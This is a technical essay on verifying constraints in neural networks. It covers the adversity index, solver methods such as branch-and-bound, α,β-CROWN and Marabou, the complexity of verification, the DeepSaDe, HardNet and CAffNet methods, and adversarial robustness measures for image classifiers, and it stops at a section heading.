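If s = 0, the third inequality forces a to be 0. If s = 1, the fourth forces a to equal z. The variable s thus replaces the "or". For the adversity index, one would minimise the change needed to break the rule instead of the change needed to reach another class. Solving this problem once per data point gives the entire curve.

Alternatively, the solver can repeat the yes-or-no query at different radii. Since a point that counts at one radius also counts at every larger one, each query can halve the remaining range. Ten queries locate the distance to within 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. An approximate method from 2016 takes less computation because it solves a single linear program, restricted to the anchor point's own on/off pattern.

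### How solvers avoid trying every pattern

The simplest complete algorithm lists every on/off pattern and solves a linear program for each. The example has at most four patterns, but a network with 300 ReLUs could have up to 2³⁰⁰, about 10⁹⁰. Practical solvers use bounds to rule out most patterns in groups.

Interval arithmetic gives the bounds that take the least computation. If each x_j lies between l_j and u_j, then the sum b + Σ w_j x_j is largest when x_j is u_j for every positive weight and l_j for every negative weight, and smallest with the opposite choice. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives bounds for every ReLU and for the output. We used it to show that h₁ is off around B. *DeepSaDe* (Goyal et al.) uses the same calculation.

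Interval bounds can be too loose to settle a query. Take another box in the example, centred on (0.40, 0.50) with radius 0.08. The rule's condition holds throughout, and both ReLUs can be on or off. The input of h₁ runs from −0.26 to 0.06, and the input of h₂ from −0.06 to 0.26. The interval bound on the output is

f ≤ 2 × 0.06 + 0.26 − 0.3 = 0.08,

which leaves room for a counterexample. But h₁ reaches 0.06 only at x₁ = 0.48, and h₂ reaches 0.26 only at x₁ = 0.32. No input does both. Troxell and colleagues build hard test cases on this weakness, because most verifiers that rely on such approximations initially treat ReLUs as independent.

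A better method keeps track of x₁ and x₂. It replaces each ReLU with a straight line that lies above it over its possible inputs. The line for h₁ goes from 0 at −0.26 to 0.06 at 0.06, and the line for h₂ from 0 at −0.06 to 0.26 at 0.26. Substituting these lines into the output gives

f ≤ 1.1875x₂ − 0.4375x₁ − 0.52875,

which is at most 0.02, at (0.32, 0.58). This is closer, but still above 0.

The solver now splits on h₁. If h₁ is off, f is at most 0.26 − 0.3 = −0.04. If h₁ is on, x₁ + x₂ must be at least 1. Since x₂ is at most 0.58 and x₁ is at most 0.48, x₁ must be at least 0.42 and x₂ at least 0.52. So x₂ is larger than x₁, and h₂ must be on as well. The output is then x₁ + 3x₂ − 2.3, which is at most −0.08. The output is negative in both cases, so the box contains no counterexample. This method is called branch-and-bound. The solver bounds the output, splits a case if the bound is inconclusive,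 and repeats.

The split also showed that h₁ cannot be on while h₂ is off. SAT solvers record such conflicts as new conditions and never try the combination again. In this network, the condition removes one of the four on/off patterns. If the two ReLUs belonged to a network with 300, it would remove a quarter of all the patterns.

### From Reluplex to α,β-CROWN

Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an early solver of this kind, in 2017. Zavatteri and colleagues describe it as a specialised version of the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs. Reluplex first treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and finds values that satisfy all the linear conditions. It then looks for a ReLU whose output does not match its input and adjusts one of the two, which may cause mismatches in other ReLUs. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only if repeated adjustments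 fail, in the hope that most ReLUs will never need a split.

Many of the same researchers followed with Marabou in 2019. It also uses the simplex method, but it analyzes the network more as a whole to tighten bounds, and it can split the cases among several processors. Goyal and colleagues used Marabou to compute the adversity index of neural networks, running a separate search for each data point. Marabou accepts only rules made of inequalities, so they could compute the index only for those.

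Most of the leading verifiers now use branch-and-bound with fast approximate bounds, which a graphics processor can compute for many cases in parallel. The best known is α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition. Its basic step is the straight-line replacement described above. The "α" refers to adjusting the slopes of the lines by gradient ascent to make the final bound as tight as possible. The "β" refers to including the conditions that come from splits, such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 in the example, without solving a full linear program for each case. The tool also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that exclude impossible combinations of values, and it can use a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks.

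NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, is closer to traditional SMT solvers and combines approximate bounds with learning from conflicts. The runner-up, Vibecheck, mixes several of these techniques. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

The progress since 2017 is clearest on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query.

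Larger networks are within reach too, as α,β-CROWN's results in the competition show:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Queries solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Image generation | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
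| CIFAR-100 image classification | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The image generators are the largest networks in this table, but only five of their inputs vary, and only within small ranges. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the CIFAR-100 benchmark, deliberately made its queries harder than average by leaving out images for which a simple bound suffices. The largest network entered in the competition has 138 million parameters, but some of its queries let only one pixel change.

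The safety certificates are especially interesting for domain constraints, because those queries cover the full range of every input. With few inputs and a small network, a verifier can sometimes check the rule everywhere, in which case an "unsatisfiable" answer proves that the domain constraint holds.

### How hard the search is in the worst case

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that deciding whether a ReLU classifier changes its label within an ℓ∞ ball is NP-complete for inputs of fixed precision. Their result extends the 2017 work on Reluplex, which showed the same for general linear properties. The problem is in NP because a computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as any other in NP, so an algorithm that solved it fast for all ReLU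 networks would give a fast way to solve every problem in NP.

The reason is that a ReLU network can represent a logical formula. An example is 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas made of clauses with three parts, such as "p or not q or r". If the inputs p, q and r are 1 for true and 0 for false, this clause fails only when p = 0, q = 1 and r = 0. The unit ReLU(q − p − r) returns 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. Subtracting one such unit per clause from 1 gives an output that reaches 1 only if every clause is true.

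Inputs strictly between 0 and 1 would break this encoding, so a second output detects them. For a variable p, it can use the expression ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1), which is 0 at p = 0 and p = 1 and positive in between. An input then satisfies the formula exactly when it makes the first output 1 and the second 0. The solver searches all inputs from 0 to 1, which form an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the point where every input is 0.5. The 2026 competition includes 100 networks built on this principle, with up to 100 variables each. Half come from satisfiable formulas and half from unsatisfiable ones, so the organisers know the right answers in advance.

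Proving that a ball contains no counterexample is coNP-complete, which means that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check once found, but nobody knows of a comparably short proof of absence that works for every network. Training is probably harder still. Marro and Lombardi show that finding weights that make a network robust at even a single point is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains NP and that most theorists believe is larger. Σ₂ᵖ fits this problem because the weights must work for every x in the ball, whereas a counterexample is a single x.

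NP-completeness alone does not determine how long the search must take. To bound that time from below, theorists often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it, as Aaronson (2026) reports, with an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in roughly exp(n/√log n) time for n variables. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) covered OpenAI's announcement of the proof in "The Exponential Time Refutation", a post on their blog *Computational Complexity*. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, but for a weaker bound that is still below exponential. The refutation removes the support for every lower bound that assumed the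 hypothesis, including any for neural-network verification.

The NP-completeness results do not depend on it, and whether P equals NP remains open. The new running time grows more slowly than an exponential but much faster than any polynomial. The result does not speed up existing verifiers. Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search for every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a formula that large.

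These results all concern the worst case, and networks for tabular data can be far from it. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs, each ReLU switches on or off along a straight line. A hundred lines divide a plane into at most 5,051 regions, so at most that many of the 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns can occur. With 13 inputs, as in the household data, the limit rises to about 8 × 10¹⁵, but a small ball usually overlaps only a few of those regions.

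### One query for every data point

The adversity index needs at least one solver answer per data point, so even short queries can add up to a long computation. The household data in *DeepSaDe* have 41,417 records and two rules, and five repetitions of five-fold cross-validation produce 25 models for each training method. Searching around every record for both rules in all 25 models could take about two million queries per method at a single radius. That would take more than two days at a tenth of a second per query, or more than three weeks at one second per query.

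Hard queries can dominate the total computing time. In one test that Ladner and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 queries, one for each test image on each of six image classifiers. It ran out of time on 2,994 queries, about 5%, and those alone took about 35 days.

The queries for one model have a lot in common, since only the anchor point changes. Several shortcuts follow from this:

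- A counterexample counts for every anchor point within δ of it. In the four-point example at δ = 0.3, the input (0.5, 0.9) settles the queries for A, C and D together.
- A proof for a large box covers every ball inside it. If the data form tight clusters, one query per cluster may clear many points.
- Bounds carry over. If a ReLU is off throughout a region, it is off in every ball within that region, and the same holds for conflicts that the solver has learned there.
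- If the counterexamples found so far all change the same few features, the solver can vary only those features first. A failure proves nothing, so it then has to run the full query.

Tree ensembles, which are widely used for tabular data, reduce the computation further. An ensemble adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree compares features with fixed thresholds until it reaches a leaf, which holds a constant, so a query needs no linear programming to evaluate the model. The solver looks for a set of leaves, one per tree, that a single input inside the ball can reach and whose sum breaks the rule. Which leaves can occur together doesn't depend on the anchor point, so a program can work this out once for the whole dataset. The output also stays constant between neighbouring thresholds. If two balls cover the same set of leaf combinations, and the rule applies in the same way to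 both balls, their queries have the same answer.

The verification competition does not yet reward such savings, because each query runs separately with its own time limit. Ladner and colleagues list a batch-processing mode among their ideas for future years.

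## Neural networks that obey the rule on the data and break it nearby

Unlike a linear model's score, which has the same slope everywhere, a neural network's score can change slope from one region to the next, so a safe prediction at a record is weaker evidence about the inputs around it. *DeepSaDe*, by Goyal and colleagues (AAAI conference, 2024), repeated the three *SaDe* tasks with small neural networks. Each has three hidden layers, with 114 ReLUs for household expenses and 90 for loans and music.

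Marabou replaced Z3 as the solver that looks for counterexamples. The anchor points are now the training and test records together, and the only radius is 0.1. The household data grew from 1,000 records to 41,417, of which 35,317 break at least one expense rule.

| Task | Training method | Constraint accuracy | Adversity index, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expenses | Penalty for both rules | 93.5% | 0.97 |
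| Loans | Semantic loss (SL) | 100% | 0.002 |
| Loans | Semantic-based regularisation (SBR) | 100% | 0.002 |
| Music genre | SL | 99.97% | 0.42 |
| Music genre | SBR | 99.97% | 0.29 |

Networks trained with DeepSaDe itself score 100% and 0 on all three tasks.

Two other tasks have no index, because Marabou handles only inequality constraints. In one, a network takes images of four handwritten digits and marks which digits occur, and the marked digits must add up to more than 10. In the other, it ranks four kinds of sushi by a person's preference, and each kind must get exactly one place.

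The search could probably have handled these rules. The sushi rule, for example, requires exactly one positive output in each of eight groups of four. A group fails if none of its outputs is positive or if some pair are both positive. That makes seven cases per group, each a plain set of inequalities, so 56 queries per record would cover the rule. These queries would have been useful because the sushi network trained with semantic loss has a constraint accuracy of 100%, but nobody knows how close its predictions come to a violation.

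### One network, two figures

The expense network breaks a rule at 6.5% of the households, but 97% of them have a counterexample nearby. Constraint accuracy doesn't count these nearby violations because it covers only the centre of each box, which is the household's own record. If the 6.5% figure holds across all the records, about 90% of the households have a permitted prediction at the centre and a forbidden one elsewhere in the box.

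The penalty is zero wherever a prediction obeys the rule, so training does little to create a margin. The penalty was already heavy, since the two expense penalties could together make up 98% of the training objective. But Goyal and colleagues chose the smallest penalty weights that gave the fewest violations on a validation set, which favours the thinnest margin that suffices at the records themselves. A heavier penalty might have lowered the index without changing constraint accuracy, so 0.97 is not necessarily the best a penalty can do.

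On music, the networks barely differ in constraint accuracy. A violation rate of 0.03% among 793 songs is an average of about a quarter of a song per network, so most networks made no forbidden prediction. Their indices still vary widely, with an average of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.28 for semantic loss. Goyal and colleagues conclude from SBR's lower index that it enforces the rule better, which seems premature because the difference of 0.13 is less than half that standard deviation and the SBR networks also classify fewer songs correctly (76.5% against 82.5%).

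The loan networks' index of 0.002 on 492 records means that about one applicant per network has a counterexample nearby. The rule does not apply to most applicants, which could make the index misleadingly low. But 40 of the records break the rule, so it applies to at least 40 applicants, who have no credit history and a low income. Even among the applicants it applies to, on average, no more than one in 40 has a counterexample nearby.

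### How far a tenth of the range reaches

As in *SaDe*, the choice of δ = 0.1 is justified by the average distance between two records, which here is 0.75 for expenses. The published statistics for the Filipino survey let us check only income.

OpenML lists the standard deviation of the incomes as 286,881 pesos. The average difference between two randomly chosen households' incomes is therefore at most √2 times that, or about 406,000 pesos (0.034 on the rescaled range). A radius of 0.1 is at least about three times this average difference.

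The same statistics limit how many households can lie outside a box. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 1/(1 + k²) of any set of values lie k or more standard deviations above the average. The box around the poorest household reaches up to 1,191,755 pesos, which is 3.29 standard deviations above the average, so at most 8.5% of households earn more than that. Conversely, at least 91% of households have the lowest income in the survey inside their own box.

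Predictions that are too high for very poor households, the weakness suspected in the linear model, could therefore also explain much of the 0.97. Suppose a household earns 250,000 pesos, and the network predicts expenses of 200,000, with 9,000 for going out. If the solver lowers only the income, to the survey's minimum of 11,285, the network would have to cut its predicted total by 94% and its prediction for going out to 564 pesos to obey the rule. It would have had hardly any records to learn this from.

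Goyal and colleagues used 127 fewer records than the survey contains. If the missing records were the richest households, the box would be narrower, but nothing in the paper suggests they were.

Other features show the opposite problem. Income is the only one of the 13 attributes that the paper names, but the survey's columns give an idea of what the rest may look like:

| Survey column | Range | Average | Change allowed by δ = 0.1 |
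|---|---|---|---|
| Household income (pesos) | 11,285 to 11,815,988 | 247,556 | 1,180,470 |
| Floor area of the house | 5 to 998 | 56 | 99 |
| Age of household head | 9 to 99 | 51 | 9 |
| Family members | 1 to 26 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Bedrooms | 0 to 9 | 2 | 0.9 |

Within the search radius, an average family's income can fall almost to zero, but its bedroom count cannot rise by one. The solver can, however, add half a bedroom. No single radius suits both columns, because a few extreme values set the scale for income but not for bedrooms.

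A logarithmic scale would suit income better. The highest income is about 1,047 times the lowest, and a tenth of that range on a log scale is a factor of 2, so the box would run from half the household's income to double. That is still a large change, but the two households would have something in common. The network doesn't need retraining, because a solver accepts any lower and upper limit for each feature. One can compute the limits separately and pass them to the solver in the original units.

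It also matters whether the box stops at the edge of the data. The first version of *SaDe* restricts the search to the permitted domain, but the *DeepSaDe* paper does not say whether its search does the same. Without that restriction, the box around an average household would run from about −933,000 to 1,428,000 pesos. A household with a negative income can obey the expense rule only if its predicted expenses are also negative, so almost any reasonable network would fail everywhere. The index of 0 for DeepSaDe's networks is some indirect evidence that the search did stop at the edge, because DeepSaDe's guarantee does not extend to negative incomes and its networks would probably have shown some violations there.

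### What counts as a nearby Beatles song

The music rule applies only when the artist is the Beatles, so the figures of 0.42 and 0.29 depend on how the data represent the artist, which Goyal and colleagues do not specify.

If a yes-or-no feature marks the Beatles, only their own songs can count at δ = 0.1. An index of 0.42 would then need at least 333 Beatles songs among the 793. This reading is hard to believe because the band released only a little over 200 songs, so the data would have to contain several versions of many of them.

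With a numeric code, the result depends on the order of the list. If 200 artists have the numbers 0 to 199, rescaled to between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.1 covers 19 places on either side. Only songs by the 38 artists nearest to the Beatles in the list would become possible Beatles songs. An index of 0.42 would require those artists and the Beatles to account for at least 42% of the songs. In an alphabetical list, the search would treat two bands as similar because their names begin with the same letter. With ten artists or fewer, neighbouring codes are more than 0.1 apart, and the code works like a yes-or-no feature.

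Most likely, the search again set the artist to the Beatles for every song, as in the first version of *SaDe*. Constraint accuracy is measured on songs that the Beatles actually recorded. So the gap between 99.97% and 0.42 reflects both the change of artist and the small distance from the data, and the paper gives no way to separate the two.

A second uncertainty is which version of the rule the search used, because the paper does not specify it. The version stated in words requires the network to classify a Beatles song as rock or pop. The formula that Goyal and colleagues use for training is stricter because it requires negative scores for classical, electronic and metal, and a positive score for rock or pop. A network that scores rock at 5 and metal at 1 classifies the song as rock but breaks the formula. If the search used the formula, some of its counterexamples may be songs that the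 network correctly classifies as rock. For the penalty-trained networks, the signs of the scores may not mean much, because adding the same number to all five scores changes neither the predicted genre nor the probabilities.

### Training records and held-out records as anchors

*SaDe* searched only around training records. *DeepSaDe* also searched around test records, to have more points and because a rule should hold on all data. The search needs no labels, so using training records is legitimate. But the penalty acts on the training records and should work best in the boxes around them, so the boxes around test records better indicate how the model will behave on new customers.

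Pooling the training and test records hides any difference between the two groups. The split is 70% training, 20% test and 10% validation, so without the validation records about 78% of the anchor points come from training. A pooled index of 0.42 could mean 0.40 around training records and 0.49 around test records, or the index could be higher around training records. In principle, the test index could even be 0 or 1. For expenses the pooling hardly matters, since a pooled index of 0.97 requires a test index of at least 0.86. Reporting the two groups separately would take no extra computation, because the solver has already produced a result for every record.

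Constraint accuracy seems to cover only the test records, so a plot of the index against the radius could not simply start from the published accuracy.

### How DeepSaDe guarantees the rule

SaDe's method does not work for a whole network, but a network's last layer is usually a linear model of the final hidden layer's outputs. Goyal and colleagues therefore leave only this layer to the solver:

1. The program starts with a range for each input feature, from the smallest to the largest value in the training data. Using interval arithmetic, it carries these ranges through the hidden layers to obtain a range for every input of the last layer.
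2. Features that the rule mentions, such as income or credit history, skip the hidden layers, and the last layer receives an unchanged copy. Without the copy, the solver would have no way to express "income below 5,000" in terms of the hidden units.
3. The rule now becomes a condition on the last layer: for every combination of values within the ranges from step 1, if the copied features meet P, the output must meet C.
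4. Before training, the solver finds last-layer weights that satisfy this condition. At each training step, ordinary gradient descent updates the hidden layers, which changes the ranges. The program then looks for new last-layer weights along the line that gradient descent would follow. If none of those satisfy the condition, it asks Z3 for weights that do and that also fit as many of the current records as possible.

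The ranges contain every value the hidden layers can produce, so a network whose last layer passes step 3 obeys the rule on every input in the domain. The index is therefore 0 if the search stays inside that domain.

The method also rejects some networks that obey the rule. Let s be a household's income, scaled from 0 to 1, and let a single hidden unit compute h = ReLU(2s). If the predicted total is 0.4h, it equals 0.8s and never exceeds income. But the program uses only the ranges of h (0 to 2) and s (0 to 1), so it rejects these weights because h = 2 and s = 0 would give a total of 0.8 with an income of 0. It would accept the same prediction if the last layer computed it as 0.8 times the copied income. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges are very wide and chose them because they are quick to compute.

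The guarantee also covers only inputs within the range of the training data. It excludes a new household that is poorer or has more family members than any in the training data. Even a household in the same survey can fall outside the range, because 30% of the households are not in the training set. The user can set wider limits by hand, but this widens the ranges in the hidden layers and makes the condition on the last layer harder to meet.

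The price in accuracy and time varies a great deal between tasks:

| Task | Measure | DeepSaDe | Competing method | Training time, DeepSaDe against competitor (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expenses | Mean squared error (lower is better) | 38.36 | 30.50 (penalty) | 102,341 against 227 |
| Loans | Accuracy | 80.0% | 80.2% (SL) | 447 against 45 |
| Music genre | Accuracy | 80.1% | 82.5% (SL) | 6,580 against 101 |
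| Digits | All labels correct | 6.6% | 23.9% (no constraint) | 227,928 against 3,215 |
| Sushi | Whole ranking correct | 11.1% | 4.1% (SL) | 17,586 against 298 |

On expenses, the squared error is 26% higher, which makes a typical error about 12% larger. That comparison covers only the 6,100 of 41,417 households whose records obey both rules. One expense network takes over 28 hours to train instead of under four minutes. The digits task loses the most accuracy, although none of its records breaks the rule. On sushi, the solver-trained network does better than the penalty-trained one. Goyal and colleagues explain that a penalty heavy enough to enforce the sushi rule outweighs the prediction error, whereas their method keeps fitting the records at every step.

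As with *SaDe*, they consider the delay acceptable when safety is at stake. That reasoning is sound if no faster method gives the same guarantee, but for some rules a faster method now does.

### Networks that satisfy constraints by design

A network can also end in a layer that corrects any forbidden output. This resembles the post-processing in *SaDe*, except that the correction is already there during training, so the rest of the network learns to work with it. Min and Azizan (2025), in *HardNet*, describe such a layer for affine constraints, meaning limits on weighted sums of the outputs. Both the weights and the limits may depend on the input. For a single constraint a·y ≤ b on an output y, the formula is

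corrected y = y − a × max(0, a·y − b) / ‖a‖²,

where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared weights. For the rule that five expenses must not exceed income, every weight is 1 and ‖a‖² is 5. If the predicted total is 3,000 pesos too high, the layer takes 600 off each expense.

HardNet extends this to several constraints at once. For the household with an income of 40,000, the network predicts 20,000 for food, 3,000 for going out and 20,000 for everything else. The smallest correction that brings both rules exactly to their limits takes 1,000 off each figure. This correction is as arbitrary as the post-processing repairs, but the network can adapt to it during training.

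The formula requires that no constraint's weights be a linear combination of the others', so there can be no more two-sided constraints than outputs. The two expense rules meet this condition. Also requiring all five expenses to be nonnegative would violate it, because there would be six weighted sums to limit and only five outputs.

*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes the restriction. For every group of constraints no larger than the number of outputs, its layer computes a candidate output that lies exactly on those constraints' limits. A trained part of the network can shift the candidate along the limits. The layer discards any candidate that breaks another constraint and returns the remaining one closest to the original output. The expense rules, with expenses required to be non-negative, give seven one-sided constraints on five outputs, so the layer computes 119 candidates.

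In one test by Zhao and colleagues, with five inequalities and three equations on five outputs, CAffNet had no violations, while HardNet violated nearly all the equations, by at most 0.014 on average. HardNet's guarantee does not cover this case. CAffNet took 1.3 seconds for 1,000 inputs, over 700 times as long as HardNet, but a dedicated optimisation program took 26 seconds. In another test, a simulated robot had to steer around obstacles. CAffNet satisfied every constraint, but its penalty for distance from the goal and steering effort was almost twice HardNet's. When Zhao and colleagues added the correction only after training, the robot got stuck beside an obstacle and never reached the goal.

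These layers correct each output as the network produces it, so their guarantee, unlike DeepSaDe's, also holds beyond the range of the training data. It requires only that a permitted output exist, and none exists for a household with a negative income and non-negative expenses.

But they cover fewer kinds of rule than DeepSaDe. The loan rule fits if the limit on the score applies only to applicants who meet the condition. The music rule does not fit directly, because "rock or pop" allows two separate sets of outputs. It can be replaced with a stricter rule that the average of the rock and pop scores must be at least as high as each of the other three scores. This guarantees the original rule but also excludes some outputs that the original allows, such as 5 for rock, −5 for pop and 1 for classical. Zhao and colleagues do something similar for the robot, which must be on the outer side of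 at least one edge of each obstacle. They replace this choice of edges with a single, slightly stricter limit. The sushi rule, which requires exactly one place for each kind, has no obvious substitute of this sort.

The adversity index is 0 at any radius for a rule that the layer enforces, as it was for post-processing. Measured on the same network without its last layer, the index still shows how often outputs near real records need correcting. These corrections can also cause sudden jumps. Zhao and colleagues note that this may happen in CAffNet when two candidates are equally close.

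The index can also test rules that were not built into the layer. In the single-constraint example, the layer subtracts 600 pesos from every expense, so a household with a predicted 400 pesos for clothing ends up with −200. The total satisfies the income rule, but the correction has made the clothing expense negative. A search for negative expenses around the records would find this household.

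## An earlier measure of the same form for image classifiers

*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) defined a measure of the same form for image classifiers five years before the adversity index. Researchers typically tested a defence by collecting adversarial examples with a search algorithm, training the network on them, and running the same algorithm again to show that it now found fewer. A different algorithm might still have found as many as before, so Bastani and colleagues wanted a measure whose definition did not refer to any algorithm.

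### Distance, frequency and severity

Their starting point is pointwise robustness, the ℓ∞ distance from an anchor point to the nearest input that the network labels differently. Two statistics summarise these distances, given a radius ε:

- Adversarial frequency is the share of anchor points whose distance is at most ε.
- Adversarial severity is the average distance among those points. A smaller value is worse, because the counterexamples are nearer.

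The four-point network from the section on solver search can serve as an example if it labels an input "positive" when its output f is above 0 and "negative" otherwise.

| Point | f | Distance to a violation of the rule | Distance to the other label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| B | −0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.125 |
| D | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |

At ε = 0.1, A and D count, so the frequency is 0.5 and the severity is (0.0125 + 0.10)/2, or about 0.056.

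### A constraint that depends on the anchor point

Adversarial frequency is the adversity index for the constraint "x has the same label as the anchor point". Unlike the loan rule, this constraint changes with the anchor point.

No point can break the label rule at its own position, the way D breaks the original rule, so the frequency at radius 0 is 0 even for a network that labels every image wrongly. If a network mistakes a 4 for a 9 and also labels every nearby image a 9, the original image counts as robust. In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues equate the frequency with one minus robust accuracy, the share of images that keep their label throughout the ball. But their formula for robust accuracy also requires the label to be correct, so the equation holds only if one leaves out the images that the network gets wrong to begin with.

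The label rule also has no useful version for the whole domain. With the loan rule, a solver can search the whole domain, instead of just the ball, for an input that breaks the rule. The closest equivalent for labels is global robustness, which requires any two inputs within ε of each other to have the same label. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) prove in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* that, however small ε is, no classifier on real-valued features satisfies this unless it gives every input the same label. To see why, take two inputs with different labels and move from one to the other in steps shorter than ε. The label must change at some step, and the two ends of that step violate the requirement. One of their example classifiers has a single feature and switches labels at about 0.695, so any two inputs just either side of that value violate the requirement.

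The whole-domain question therefore has the same answer for every classifier worth using, so we can't use it to distinguish good classifiers from bad ones. For the same reason, the frequency always reaches 1 once the balls cover the domain, whereas the adversity index stays at 0 for a model that satisfies its rule everywhere.

The radius also matters more for image classifiers. Approving an excluded loan applicant is an error at any distance from the data, but a change of label is an error only if the correct label stays the same, and an image far enough from a 3 can be a real 8. Bastani and colleagues want the radius, ε, to be small enough that a person would still see the same thing. They use 20 on the pixel scale of 0 to 255, or about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

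### Searching a single linear region

Bastani and colleagues write down the exact search problem but consider it intractable, so they search only the region around the anchor point where every ReLU stays in the state it has at that point. With b for a ReLU's input and a for its output, the conditions are:

- if the ReLU's input at the anchor point is positive, then b ≥ 0 and a = b;
- if it is zero or negative, then b ≤ 0 and a = 0.

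(Bastani and colleagues print the two output formulas the wrong way round at this step, although their exact encoding is correct.)

The network is linear in this region, so a single linear program finds the smallest change that gives a chosen label the highest score. The method first solves the program with only the equations, then adds whichever inequalities the solution violates and solves again. This cut the time per image from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds.

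The method also tries only the label with the second-highest score at the anchor point, and that label is not always the nearest. For example, if it trails by 1 point and a change of one unit can close the gap by at most 2 points, it is 0.5 units away. A third label that trails by 2 points, with a gap that closes by 10 points per unit, is only 0.2 units away.

Both shortcuts leave out possible counterexamples, so the computed distance to the nearest one is either exact or too large. The method may therefore miss some anchor points that should count, but it never counts one wrongly, so it can understate the frequency but not overstate it.

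The method can get a single distance badly wrong, as it does for point B. At B, the input to the second ReLU is exactly 0, so the method treats that ReLU as off. The first ReLU is also off, so f equals −0.3 throughout the region. The linear program therefore finds no input there where f is positive, although one lies just over 0.15 from B. The method gets the other three distances right, so at ε = 0.16 it reports a frequency of 0.75 instead of 1.

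Severity has no such guarantee. Distances that are too large raise the average, but an anchor point the method misses drops out of the average, which can lower it. Without B, the severity at ε = 0.16 is 0.079 instead of 0.097.

### Three searches on one network

Bastani and colleagues tested the method on LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. They compared it with two gradient-based searches on the 10,000 test images, all at ε = 20:

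- The fastest search takes one step, moving every pixel by 20 in the direction that increases the error. It found a counterexample for a single image.
- An older and slower search, from 2014, gradually adjusts the image to trade off the size of the change against the score of the target label. It found counterexamples for 1.32% of the images.
- The linear program found them for 7.15%.

So a researcher could have reported 1, 132 or 715 vulnerable images for the same network at the same radius. All three counts are lower bounds, and only the largest is much use for estimating the true frequency.

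The comparison slightly disadvantages the older search. Pixel values must be whole numbers, and rounding a counterexample's values can restore the original label. Bastani and colleagues therefore accepted a counterexample from the older search only if the new label led by at least a small margin. A wider margin would have prevented more rounding failures, but the search would have found far fewer counterexamples.

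They then generated a counterexample for every training image, added the counterexamples to the training set and continued training LeNet. They ran two rounds of this with the older search and, separately, two rounds with the linear program.

| Network | Accuracy | Frequency, older search | Frequency, linear program | Severity, linear program (pixel steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% | 12.4 |
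| Retrained on the older search's finds | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% | 12.4 |
| Retrained on the linear program's finds | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% | 11.7 |

Retraining the network on counterexamples found by the older search reduced the number of vulnerable images by a quarter, as measured by that same search. The linear program showed a drop of only 18 from 715, which could easily be chance, so the network had mostly learned to withstand the older search's way of finding counterexamples.

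The fall from 7.15% to 5.03% in the last row may also be partly overfitting, because the method that measured it also supplied the training examples. The older search, which is the independent check in this case, found 112 vulnerable images instead of 132. This suggests a real improvement, but a difference of 20 images in one retrained network is weak evidence.

A larger network with 23 layers did much worse. It classifies CIFAR-10 photographs with 91.31% accuracy, but the linear program found counterexamples for 61.5% of the images, at an average distance of 2.82 pixel steps. One round of retraining lowered the share of images with counterexamples to 59.6% and raised the average distance to 3.88 steps. The 61.5% figure is probably a large underestimate, since the modern attack in Salvatore and colleagues' test succeeded on every correctly labelled image with changes of at most 8 steps.

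### Networks that learn to defeat one search

A more extreme version of the LeNet result is now a well-known problem in adversarial training, which generates counterexamples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Finding the counterexamples with a one-step search takes little compute, but the training can suddenly collapse, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) describes how robustness to multi-step searches drops to 0% within a few passes through the data, while robustness to the one-step search rises rapidly.

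Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, give the figures for a CIFAR-10 network at two moments of the same training run:

| Moment in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under the one-step search | Under a ten-step search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best result against the ten-step search | 54.69% | 34.31% | 26.01% |
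| End of training | 80.80% | 76.62% | 0% |

Anyone who measured robustness with the one-step search would choose the network from the end of training, which has no robustness to the stronger search. The paper's explanation is that the one-step changes come to contain a pattern typical of the image's correct class. The network can then use that pattern to classify the altered image correctly, much as a network with a planted backdoor responds to its trigger.

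An adversity index computed with an exact solver isn't subject to this kind of overfitting. If the solver proves that a ball contains no counterexample, no other search can find one there, however the network was trained. Training can still make the queries so hard that the solver leaves many of them unanswered.

### What severity adds to the frequency

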